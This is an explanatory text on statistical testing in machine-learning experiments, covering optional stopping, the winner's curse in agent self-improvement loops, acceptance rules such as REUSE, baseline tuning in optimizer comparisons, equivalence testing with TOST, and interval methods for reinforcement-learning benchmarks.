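A team that gets a p-value of 0.08 may train a few more models and test again, which statisticians call *optional stopping*. Each new test is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance. Suppose two recipes are equal, their run-to-run spread is known, and the team tests after every five runs of each. The false-positive rate is 5% with one test, about 8% with up to two, 14% with up to five and 19% with up to ten. With no limit on the number of runs, the team would eventually get a significant result.

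The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and use a stricter cutoff for each. With five equally spaced tests, a cutoff of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Other tests let a researcher check after every new result. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe one called PACE, which works like a series of bets. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the questions that exactly one of two systems answers correctly. If the systems are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the correct one on each of these questions. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the new system each time. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the new system is the correct one and by 0.5 if it is not. The new system passes at the 5% level once the stake reaches 20.

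In a fair game, the expected stake is always 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. The same method could compare paired training runs, with one bet on each pair. Recipe B would pass after winning eight pairs in a row, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly five pairs would need only five wins.

Betting half the stake each time is a poor way to detect small gains. One win doesn't make up for one loss, so the stake tends to grow only if the new system wins more than about 63% of the bets. If scores from independent training runs follow a bell curve, this requires a true lead of about half the standard deviation between runs. Smaller bets could detect smaller leads but would take longer to detect large ones.

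### Why the best result overstates its gain

Even when the best of several changes is a real improvement, its measured gain is usually larger than its true gain, an effect called the *winner's curse*. This happens because the change with the highest score is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

Hu and Tang give a formula for its size. Suppose a team tests K changes whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of s, and measures each change's score with a standard error of e. If both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring change overstates its gain by an average of

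κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected highest value among K random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four changes, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. Luck in the baseline adds the same error to every gain, so it doesn't affect which change wins, and it averages out to zero if the baseline's score is fresh.

For 20 changes with five runs each and a run-to-run spread of 0.16 points, e is about 0.07. If none of the changes has an effect, s is zero and the winner will appear to gain about 0.13 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the winner will score about 0.23 points above the average change, of which 0.15 will be real and 0.08 will be luck. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of a prize animal's advantage its offspring will inherit.

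The winner's curse can also affect a single change if the team looks only at changes it accepts. Suppose a change makes a model worse by one standard error. Its measured effect is right on average, but the team accepts it only when noise makes it look like an improvement. When that happens, the measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

Retraining the winner and the baseline with new seeds removes the bias, because the luck that made the change win doesn't carry over. If the team chooses one winner before the new runs and tests only that change on them, it also doesn't need to correct for the 20 original tests. If the winner fails and the team tries the second-best change, it is again running multiple tests.

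### AI agents that keep whatever scores better

AI agents can test far more changes than a person would. In AutoResearch, a loop demonstrated by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training program, trains for about five minutes and reads the validation loss. It keeps the edit if the loss fell and otherwise undoes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to the loss being a "scalar and unambiguous" signal.

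However, the loss can also fall by chance. When Zanolini and Le compared single training runs of a small model, the check accepted, 8 times out of 20, an edit that only renamed a variable, which is consistent with the expected rate of one half. To lower the rate to 5%, the check would have to require the loss to fall by about 2.3 times the run-to-run spread.

What happens over a long search depends on how the agent treats the current best recipe. Suppose it tries 100 useless edits with one run each:

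- If the agent retrains the current best for every comparison, it will accept about 50 of the edits.
- If it compares each edit with the best score so far, it will accept only about four. But that stored score will end up about 2.5 spreads above the recipe's true mean, and the log will look like a series of steady improvements. An edit that truly raises the mean by one spread will then have less than a 10% chance of acceptance.

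Some agents already check for noise. In Prime Intellect's experiments on training a small language model in fewer steps, the instructions gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these attempts were concentrated near the top of the results. This doesn't prove that measuring the noise helped, since better AI models may be more likely to measure it.

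### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang studied loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). A loop starts with a one-sentence instruction. In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on the same small *selection set* of questions every round and keeps the best if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang call this rule *greedy*. They measured true accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

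The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. The winner's curse formula predicted the average exaggeration in the first round well. With 16 selection questions, accepted rewrites overstated their gains by 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they overstated them by 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

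For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than true accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On Banking77, the average reported gain in loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

More selection questions also led to better instructions on TREC. The true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 14.0 to 20.4 for one with 7 billion. On GSM8K, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

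Hu and Tang expected stricter acceptance rules to help, but none of the three they tested in the main study beat the greedy rule over whole runs:

- McNemar's test at the 5% level reduced the true gain on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.
- Choosing the best rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy on average, with a standard error of 1.2.
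- A rule that used a pilot study to estimate how likely rewrites were to help ended 2.1 points below greedy, with a standard error of 1.1.

The second and third differences could be due to chance. The first is easy to explain if the selection set has only 16 questions. A rewrite then passes a one-sided McNemar test only if it answers at least five more questions correctly than the current instruction, a gain of 31 points, so the test rejects most real improvements along with the useless rewrites.

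The greedy rule may also become stricter by itself. Because the questions stay the same, an instruction that wins partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score. The results fit this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

One recommendation is to score the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop has never used. This removed the bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, though the remaining error is still as large as many of the gains.

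The loops in these experiments changed only the instructions, without retraining a model, so the noise came from the choice of test questions and not from training seeds. The formula applies to both kinds of noise. The results for acceptance rules may not carry over to training loops, because the loops tested here kept reusing the same questions, while a training loop can draw new seeds for every comparison.

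### Controlling false promotions with REUSE

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed a rule called REUSE for loops that test changes repeatedly on the same examples. They distinguish three reasons such a loop can accept changes that are not real improvements: it picks the luckiest of several candidates in each round, it tests over many rounds, and its later candidates build on what earlier scores revealed about the test set. Standard corrections account for the first two but not the third.

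REUSE tells the program that proposes changes only whether it accepted a candidate, never the scores. The proposals can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of earlier decisions, and REUSE divides the allowed error rate among all the sequences that could have occurred. With K candidates per round, the cutoff in round t after p promotions is

α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

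where α is the overall error rate and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had promotions. REUSE uses part of this allowance for the test and the rest to calculate a minimum for the true gain.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule with a language model that improved a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and they repeated it 30 times for each rule. A promotion counted as false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. "True gain" is the final improvement on those examples, in percentage points:

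| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 test examples | True gain, 2,000 test examples | True gain, 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| McNemar, 5% level | 4 of about 190 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 0 of about 40 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of about 95 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

The highest share of false promotions among the rules tested was 20.7%. REUSE had none, but its final programs were no better than those from keeping the best candidate. This agrees with Hu and Tang's finding about whole runs. In this experiment, the benefit of a strict rule was that readers could believe each recorded improvement.

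The experiment provides less evidence about the third cause. The Bonferroni rule doesn't account for it and had no false promotions either. Even REUSE's advantage over McNemar's test could be luck. At McNemar's false-promotion rate of 2%, 95 promotions would include no false ones about 13% of the time.

It is also unclear why REUSE made so much more progress than Bonferroni with 2,000 examples. With eight candidates and a 5% error rate, REUSE's first-round cutoff is 0.0016, which is much less strict than Bonferroni's constant 0.00003. But after one promotion, REUSE's cutoff falls to about 0.000001 by round five, which is stricter than Bonferroni's. REUSE also lets the proposing program first choose a single candidate using separate development data, which makes the cutoffs less strict and may explain some of the difference.

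As in Hu and Tang's study, the noise came from the choice of test examples, so the guarantee doesn't cover luck in training.

### Searching first and confirming later

Other researchers let the agent search with a lenient rule and apply a strict test only at the end. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had a language-model agent develop training recipes for programs that steer spacecraft, judging its edits by single runs. After the search, the researchers measured the run-to-run spread, retrained the best recipe with new seeds and required it to beat the baseline by a fixed margin. They also removed the agent's edits one at a time to see which mattered. On both steering problems, the final recipe beat the baseline by many times the run-to-run spread.

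*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) took a similar approach to improving an AI agent that answers financial questions. During the search, the researchers used a single run to decide whether to keep each change. The paper says this check "filters changes, it does not prove them". They then ran the final version and the baseline three times each on new questions and applied a decision rule they had written beforehand. A version meant to lower costs passed, but one meant to raise accuracy did not.

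Researchers in finance can't rerun market history with a new seed, so they have to set some of the data aside. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes trading strategies and can use the final stretch of market data only once. One strategy had a Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, of nearly 3 in both earlier stages but only 0.26 on the final data.

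## What does a significant difference leave unproven?

When the team trained both recipes on five shared seeds, recipe B led by 0.30 points, and the paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.003. A paper would probably report this as "B beats A, p = 0.003". Readers of such a line tend to draw conclusions that the test can't support.

### The probability that B is better

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the recipes are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are. A p-value of 0.003 therefore doesn't mean that B is better with a probability of 99.7%. That probability also depends on other evidence. If B differed from A only in the name of a variable, the p-value would have to come from luck or a bug, whereas the same p-value would leave very little doubt if five other teams had already found the same gain. For the same reason, the share of false gains among significant results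 depends on how many of the tested changes really help.

The p-value also isn't the chance that a repeat of the experiment will fail. Suppose a large experiment gives a p-value of 0.003 and the true gain equals the observed one. An identical experiment would then be significant at the 5% level about 84% of the time, and it would give a p-value of 0.003 or lower only half the time.

Misreadings like these led the American Statistical Association (ASA) to publish a statement in 2016, its first position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, write that nothing in it was new and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades, "to little avail". The statement has six principles:

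1. A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model.
2. It is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
3. Scientific conclusions and business decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
4. Researchers should disclose all the analyses they ran, because selective reporting makes the published p-values nearly impossible to interpret.
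5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result.
6. By itself, it is not a good measure of the evidence about a hypothesis.

The "model" in the first principle includes both the null hypothesis and the assumptions of the test, such as the bell curve in the team's paired t-test.

### Size and importance

A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as on the size of the gap. With independent seeds and the team's run-to-run spread of 0.16 points, each of these results would give a p-value of about 0.003:

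| Runs of each recipe | B's lead in points | Extra correct pictures out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

With 60,000 runs of each recipe, as many as Jordan did with one network, a lead of less than 0.003 points, or about a quarter of a picture, would be enough for a significant result. Williams attributes this to the t-value, which grows with the square root of the number of observations. Few changes to a recipe have exactly zero effect, so a team with enough compute could get a significant result for almost any of them.

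Whether a gain matters also depends on how good the baseline is. Williams points out that going from 95% to 96% accuracy removes a fifth of the errors, while a one-point gain matters much less for a model that is wrong 25% of the time. The team's gain of 0.30 points removes 30 of 560 errors, or about 5%. That could be worth having if B takes no more compute than A, but might not be if B takes twice as much. The test can't show whether the gain is worth the extra compute, because it uses only the accuracy scores.

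### The same lead on other pictures

The team tested all of its models on the same test set. Jordan's 2023 experiments show how much a good score can depend on the particular images in a test set. After 64 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, Jordan's network had an average accuracy of 94.42%, and some seeds scored above 95%. Anyone who picked one of those seeds could have reported a tenth fewer errors than the average.

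To find out whether lucky seeds were really better, Jordan divided the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. Judging by the spread, the top quarter of runs on the first half must have been roughly 0.27 points above average there. The same runs were only 0.02 points above average on the second half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Jordan estimated that the accuracy of different runs would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, compared with 0.15 on the test set of 10,000 pictures. The highest-scoring seeds had mostly produced models that happened to suit the pictures in that test set.

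This doesn't hold for every kind of training. After only four passes through the data, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited pictures was 0.52 points, so some of those models really were better than others. Jordan also found real differences among 1,000 BERT-Large models fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Differences between seeds also grew when the test data were unlike the training data. Networks trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

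Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of lucky seeds, but it doesn't remove any advantage that the choice of test pictures gives one recipe. Suppose the test set has 10,000 pictures, and B's success rate is 50 percentage points higher than A's on 260 of them, 50 points lower on another 200, and equal on the rest. B then leads by 0.30 points, and with enough runs the team could measure this lead almost perfectly. But the lead would vary across different sets of 10,000 pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 points. The 95% interval for B's lead on pictures of this kind would therefore be about 0.09 to 0.51 points, however many models the team trained. With only 1,000 test pictures in the same proportions, the margin would be ±0.66 points, which is larger than the lead itself, so no number of runs could show that B is better on new pictures.

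*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an extreme example. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each model always gives the same answers. Rerunning both models on these questions would produce the same two-question lead every time. But either score could easily change by five on a different 100 questions, so B's lead is no evidence that it would do better on them.

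A team can also make the problem worse by adjusting its recipe to the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that models whose settings had been chosen on the test set had a clear and unfair advantage over models whose settings had been chosen on separate validation data. When all the models were tuned on the test set, their ranking rarely changed.

### A tuned recipe against an untuned baseline

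A badly tuned baseline is another source of misleading gains. If recipe A's learning rate is too low, it is too low in every run. B will beat A with one seed after another, and extra runs will only make the p-value smaller.

Research on optimizers for language models has had this problem. Many papers have reported that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined a baseline that several of those papers had used, a model with about 100 million parameters and settings borrowed from GPT-3. They made training up to twice as fast by changing only AdamW's learning rate. A poorly tuned baseline could therefore account for a speedup as large as most of those reported.

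Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because their best settings differ. One setting that differs is weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. The Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

Wen and colleagues therefore tuned 11 optimizers separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept each change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. In one case, a longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That difference is 25 times the typical run-to-run spread in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the models are about the same size, so it would have been highly significant with a handful of runs.

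The speedup is an estimate of how many times as much training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as the other optimizer. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline. The best ones, including Muon, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately. Their speedup fell from 1.4 for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 for those with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon no longer improved results on practical benchmarks. It averaged 66.98% over ten tests, while AdamW averaged 67.15%.

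A significant gain on a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one, though later work disputes that the gain has to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the model and found a speedup of nearly 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup quickly disappeared with the wrong adjustments, so poor settings can hide a real gain as well as create a false one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the sequel to the original study, Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but a modified version was 20% to 30% faster.

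Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of one reported gain came from tuning. The new method changes Muon's weight decay during training. When both versions of Muon used the same settings, the new one was ahead by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, and the run-to-run spread was 0.001. With three runs of each, a gap that size would have a p-value of about two in a million. After Xin tuned each version separately, the gap fell to 0.0026. The new method still won on all four seeds, so the two versions seem to differ, but more than 90% of the apparent gain came from the settings.

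Even with careful tuning, researchers have to decide which resource to give the two recipes in equal amounts. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 configurations of Muon and 23 of AdamW on each of four tasks, then trained the best ones with five shared seeds. With equal amounts of training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. If the optimizers were equally good, one or the other would win all 20 pairs in about two of every million experiments.

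But Muon took more than twice as long to process the same data. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the optimizers at equal training time, AdamW was ahead by about 3% and 7% on the two language tasks, while Muon kept its lead on the two image tasks. They warn that larger models or faster software could change the result. More seeds would make both comparisons more precise, but the choice of optimizer would still depend on whether data or time was scarcer.

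### A higher mean but a worse best or worst run

The t-test compares mean scores, but the recipe with the higher mean doesn't win every time. If the team trained each recipe once more, with unrelated seeds, A would beat B about 9% of the time.

Recipe A could even be the better choice for a team that trains many models and keeps the best. Suppose A's scores average 94.4 with a spread of 0.4 points, and B's average 94.7 with a spread of 0.1. With 21 runs of each, Welch's test would typically give a p-value of about 0.003 in favor of B. But the best of A's 21 runs would score about 95.2 on average, compared with about 94.9 for the best of B's. Some of A's advantage would be luck with the test pictures, as with Jordan's seeds, but most of it would probably be real, because such luck accounts for a spread of only about 0.15 points in Jordan's network.

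B could also fail more often. Suppose A always scores close to 94.4, while B scores about 95.0 in nine runs out of ten and 92.0 in the tenth. B's mean is again 94.7, and 90 runs of each recipe would give a p-value of about 0.003. A team that ran B only once would have a 10% chance of getting a model 2.4 points worse than A's.

Real scores can be more uneven than this. Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, trained a small language model to choose the right software function for a user's request. They compared ordinary training with several methods that also use the judgments of a larger "teacher" model:

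| Training method | Scores of individual runs (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 87.4, 85.6, 75.7, 85.6, 83.8, 77.5 | 82.6 |
| Teacher introduced gradually | 85.6, 81.1, 83.8, 79.3 | 82.5 |
| Teacher weighted by its confidence | 74.8, 64.9, 67.6, 88.3 | 73.9 |
| Teacher used only where it is right | 86.5, 83.8, 0.9 | 57.1 |

The highest score, 88.3%, came from a method whose mean was almost nine points below that of ordinary training. This is weak evidence that the method can produce the best model, since the best run without a teacher got only one fewer of the 111 test questions right. Training with the gradual teacher and training without a teacher have practically the same mean, but their worst runs scored 79.3% and 75.7%. That difference is uncertain too, because there were six runs without a teacher and only four with the gradual one, and the lowest score tends to drop as runs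 are added.

In the last row, the mean of 57.1% isn't close to any of the three scores. Two runs did about as well as ordinary training. In the third run, the model wrote out its reasoning but almost always stopped before naming a function.

Failed runs also distort the mean in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which trained a language model with eight seeds. Five runs reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the others ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The mean is about 23, but six of the eight models did better. For scores like these, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* separates how often a run succeeds from how well the successful runs do. A team that can repeat a failed run will care mostly about the second figure, while one that can train only once needs both.

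### Problems with the test or with the experiment?

Many of these problems come from the design of the experiment and would remain if the team replaced the t-test with another method. Xin's first comparison would have produced a narrow confidence interval around a gain of 0.035, and the interval would have been as misleading as the p-value. The statistician Yoav Benjamini titled his comment, published with the ASA statement, "It's not the p-values' fault". Some problems do come from the p-value itself, however, since even in a perfect experiment it doesn't give the probability that B is better or the size of its lead.

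In a well-designed experiment, a significance test is still useful for ruling out chance variation between runs as a plausible explanation for a difference. Sumit and colleagues' result needed both a better design and a significance test. Adding descriptions of the functions to the model's instructions seemed to raise accuracy by 3.8 points, but the researchers had evaluated the two versions on different tests. When they trained each version with three seeds and evaluated both on the same test, the version with descriptions scored 2.7 points lower.

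The new design had removed the difference between the tests. But the scores had standard deviations of 6.3 and 10.9 points, and Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.7. Chance could easily explain the 2.7-point difference, so Sumit and colleagues did not claim that the descriptions did harm.

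## Which methods answer the questions a p-value cannot?

Suppose the team wants to know whether recipe E, which takes half as long to train as recipe A, is as good as A. With five independent runs of each, E leads by 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.10, and Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.63. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.18 to 0.28 points, so E could still be noticeably worse. The non-significant result doesn't prove the recipes are equal, because training fewer models makes such a result more likely even when the recipes differ.

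### Equality within a margin

No number of runs can show that two recipes have exactly the same mean. A team can only show that the difference is smaller than an *equivalence margin* δ, which should be the smallest difference that would change its decision. The usual method is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. It comes from trials of generic drugs, whose makers have to show that the body absorbs them about as well as the original. Its null hypothesis is that the recipes differ by at least δ. For an observed difference D with standard error SE, it uses two t-values:

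t₁ = (D + δ) / SE

t₂ = (D − δ) / SE

A high t₁ is evidence against E being worse by δ or more, and a low t₂ is evidence against E being better by δ or more. The recipes count as equivalent only if both tests are significant, so the p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two. With a margin of 0.2 points, t₁ is 2.5 and t₂ is −1.5. The one-sided p-values are 0.019 and 0.086, so the team can't claim equivalence at the 5% level.

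TOST at the 5% level is significant exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. Here the interval is 0.05 ± 1.86 × 0.10, or −0.14 to 0.24, which extends past 0.2, so TOST is not significant. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error on its own side. Running two tests needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a false claim of equivalence requires a false positive in the one test whose null hypothesis is true.

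The same scores would have established equivalence with a margin of 0.25 points, so the team has to fix the margin before it sees the scores. It may also need only half of the equivalence test. Because E is faster, the team only has to rule out that E is worse than A by 0.2 points or more, and doesn't have to rule out that E is better. This *non-inferiority test* gives a p-value of 0.019, so the team could switch to E.

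### A comparison with a 3% chance of success

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, by Knopov and Shvai, reexamines an experiment that Knopov published earlier in 2026. The experiment compared two ways of generating sample pictures while training an image classifier that also learns what its training pictures look like. The score was AUROC averaged over five other picture collections. AUROC here is the probability that the model rates a random picture from another collection as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 picture.

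| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampler | 0.6998 | 0.7047 | 0.7022 |
| New sampler | 0.7003 | 0.7155 | 0.7079 |

The means differ by less than 0.006, which is within the margin of 0.01. Knopov had set that margin because a smaller gain would not justify the more complicated new sampler. TOST does not establish that the two methods are equivalent (p = 0.33). The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the equivalence range of −0.01 to 0.01.

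The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. With the same spread, even an observed gap of zero would have given an interval of about ±0.037. Knopov and Shvai simulated 2,000 such experiments with two identical methods. Only about 3% showed equivalence, and in those, each method's runs happened to give unusually similar results.

If two methods are truly equal, the number of runs of each that TOST needs is

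n = 2 (σ/δ)² (z₁ + z₂)²

where σ is the run-to-run spread. At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 1.282, the value that cuts off 10% of a bell curve, because the 20% of failures can occur at either end of the margin. This makes n about 17 (σ/δ)². Detecting a difference of size δ takes about 16 (σ/δ)² runs, so it costs about as much to show that a difference is smaller than the margin as to detect one of that size.

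With a spread of 0.0080 and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives 11 runs of each method, which a correction for small samples raises to 12. A margin of 0.005 would take 45. These counts also assume that the methods are equal. If the true gap is the observed 0.0056, 12 runs of each have only 36% power at the 0.01 margin, and 80% power takes about 42.

The estimate of 12 is rough because it relies on a spread measured from two runs of each method. If results follow a bell curve, the true requirement could be anything from 4 runs to about 430. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot with four to six runs of each method. They tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small networks that differ only in their seeds. Experiments planned from five-run pilots established equivalence 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%, mostly because the pilots underestimated the spread. Planning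 with a deliberately high estimate, the upper 80% confidence bound of the pilot variance, raised the success rate to between 78% and 80% but took about one and a half times as many runs.

TOST also compares only means, and it can give the wrong result when failures are rare. If one recipe fails completely in 10% of runs, a sample of five runs will contain no failures 59% of the time. A researcher may then conclude from the test that two recipes are equivalent when their true means are far apart.

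A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough for two methods to count as equivalent. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning the 25 retrained copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues released. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the difference was 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. One learning rate is almost certainly better, but by less than one point.

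### When three runs were enough

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, established equivalence with three runs of each model. A standard language model uses the same internal computation to predict the next token and to store information for later ones. The team built a model that separates the two tasks, and compared it with two others that do extra computation without the separation. One of those two also has about 80% higher peak memory use because it keeps more in memory.

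Both comparison models had 131 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens. TOST with a margin of 0.01 nats gave a p-value of 0.0034, so at this size the extra memory gave no gain larger than 0.01 nats.

Three runs were enough because the scores varied little between runs. The t-values reported for the other comparisons imply a spread of about 0.0025 nats, so the margin was about four times the spread. In Knopov's experiment, the margin was only 1.25 times the spread.

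The p-value makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Monea and colleagues tested this pair because their main results already suggested that the two models were equal. They justified the margin by its being smaller than the gaps to their other models, not by what difference would matter to a user. They limit the claim to this one model size. At 53 million parameters, where they trained each model once, the two differed by 0.013 nats, which is outside the margin.

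### Intervals for the size of a gain

A confidence interval estimates the size of a gain more directly than a p-value does. Welch's method gave an interval of 0.07 to 0.53 points for recipe B's lead over A. The interval has to be for the difference between the two means. Separate intervals for the means would be 94.2 to 94.6 for A and 94.5 to 94.9 for B, and a reader who took their overlap as a sign of no difference would miss a significant result.

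Intervals are harder to calculate when a benchmark has many tasks and only a few runs on each, as in reinforcement learning. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Most papers had trained each algorithm three or five times and reported its median score over the games, with no interval. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each and drew small groups of those runs to measure how much the median varied. It took 50 to 100 runs to make the median reasonably precise, far more than most projects can run. For one pair of algorithms, the published medians may have ranked the worse one higher.

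They recommend getting more information from the runs that researchers can afford:

- *Stratified bootstrap intervals.* The program resamples the runs separately for each game and recalculates the overall score each time. Three runs on 26 games provide 78 scores, so the interval for the overall score is more reliable than one for a single game.
- *The interquartile mean.* This is the average of the middle half of all scores. An ordinary mean can depend on one game, and two of the algorithms they examined scored more than 50 times the human level on a James Bond game. The median has the opposite problem, because an algorithm could score zero on almost half of the games without changing it.
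- *Performance profiles.* These are curves that show what share of runs exceeds each possible score.
- *Probability of improvement.* This is the chance that a run of the new algorithm beats a run of the old one on a randomly chosen task.

For M tasks, the formula for the last one is

P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ P(Xₘ > Yₘ)

where Xₘ and Yₘ are the scores of single runs of the two algorithms on task m. On one task, the probability can be estimated by comparing every run of one recipe with every run of the other. B won 22 of its 25 comparisons with A and tied two, so its probability of improvement is 23/25, or 92%.

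Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that one algorithm outperforms another on Procgen, a set of 16 games, using ten runs of each algorithm per game. For several published improvements, this probability was only 50% to 70%, and for one it was 40% to 50%.

If an algorithm's average gain on one task were known with certainty to be half the run-to-run spread, its probability of improvement would still be 64%, and extra runs would not raise it. The remaining 36% is therefore not the chance that the improvement is an illusion. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of a gain, so an algorithm that is reliably 1% better on every game gets the same value as one that is reliably twice as good.

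The bootstrap intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. They also apply only to the games in the benchmark, because the program resamples runs and not games.

### Almost stochastic order

Recipes with uneven scores can change places depending on which summary a researcher picks. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, repeat an example in which thousands of models learned to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with different settings and seeds. They compare two optimizers by the percentage of words that the models labeled correctly:

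| | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.24 | 91.90 |
| Median | 93.19 | 93.49 |
| Worst model | 17.46 | 14.20 |
| Best model | 95.56 | 95.73 |

One recipe is better throughout if its worst run beats the other's worst, its median beats the other's median, and so on at every rank. Statisticians call this *stochastic order*. Real scores seldom meet such a strict condition, so Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, proposed testing neural networks for *almost stochastic order*, which allows some exceptions. The test measures the exceptions with a violation ratio:

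ε = ∫ᵥ (F⁻¹(q) − G⁻¹(q))² dq / ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(q) − G⁻¹(q))² dq

F⁻¹(q) is the score that a share q of the new recipe's runs fall below, and G⁻¹(q) is the same for the old recipe. The integral in the numerator covers only the values of q at which the new recipe is worse. A ratio of 0 means the new recipe is better at every q, and a ratio of 1 means the old one is.

When both recipes have the same number of runs, computing ε starts with sorting each recipe's scores and subtracting them rank by rank. ε is then the sum of the squared differences at the ranks where the new recipe loses, divided by the sum of the squared differences at all ranks. Recipe B leads A by 0.3 points at every rank, so ε is 0. If B's worst run had scored 94.0 instead of 94.5, B would trail by 0.2 at the lowest rank, and ε would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 4 × 0.09), or 0.10.

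A few runs give only a rough estimate of ε, so the test uses an upper confidence bound. At 95% confidence, this is

ε_min = ε + 1.645 σ̂ √((n + m) / nm)

where n and m are the numbers of runs and σ̂ comes from a bootstrap. The new recipe passes if ε_min is below a threshold. In theory, anything under 0.5 favors the new recipe, but Ulmer and colleagues recommend 0.2. In their simulations with that threshold, the test gave no more false positives than the usual tests, and its rate fell as the number of scores grew. It also missed more real differences.

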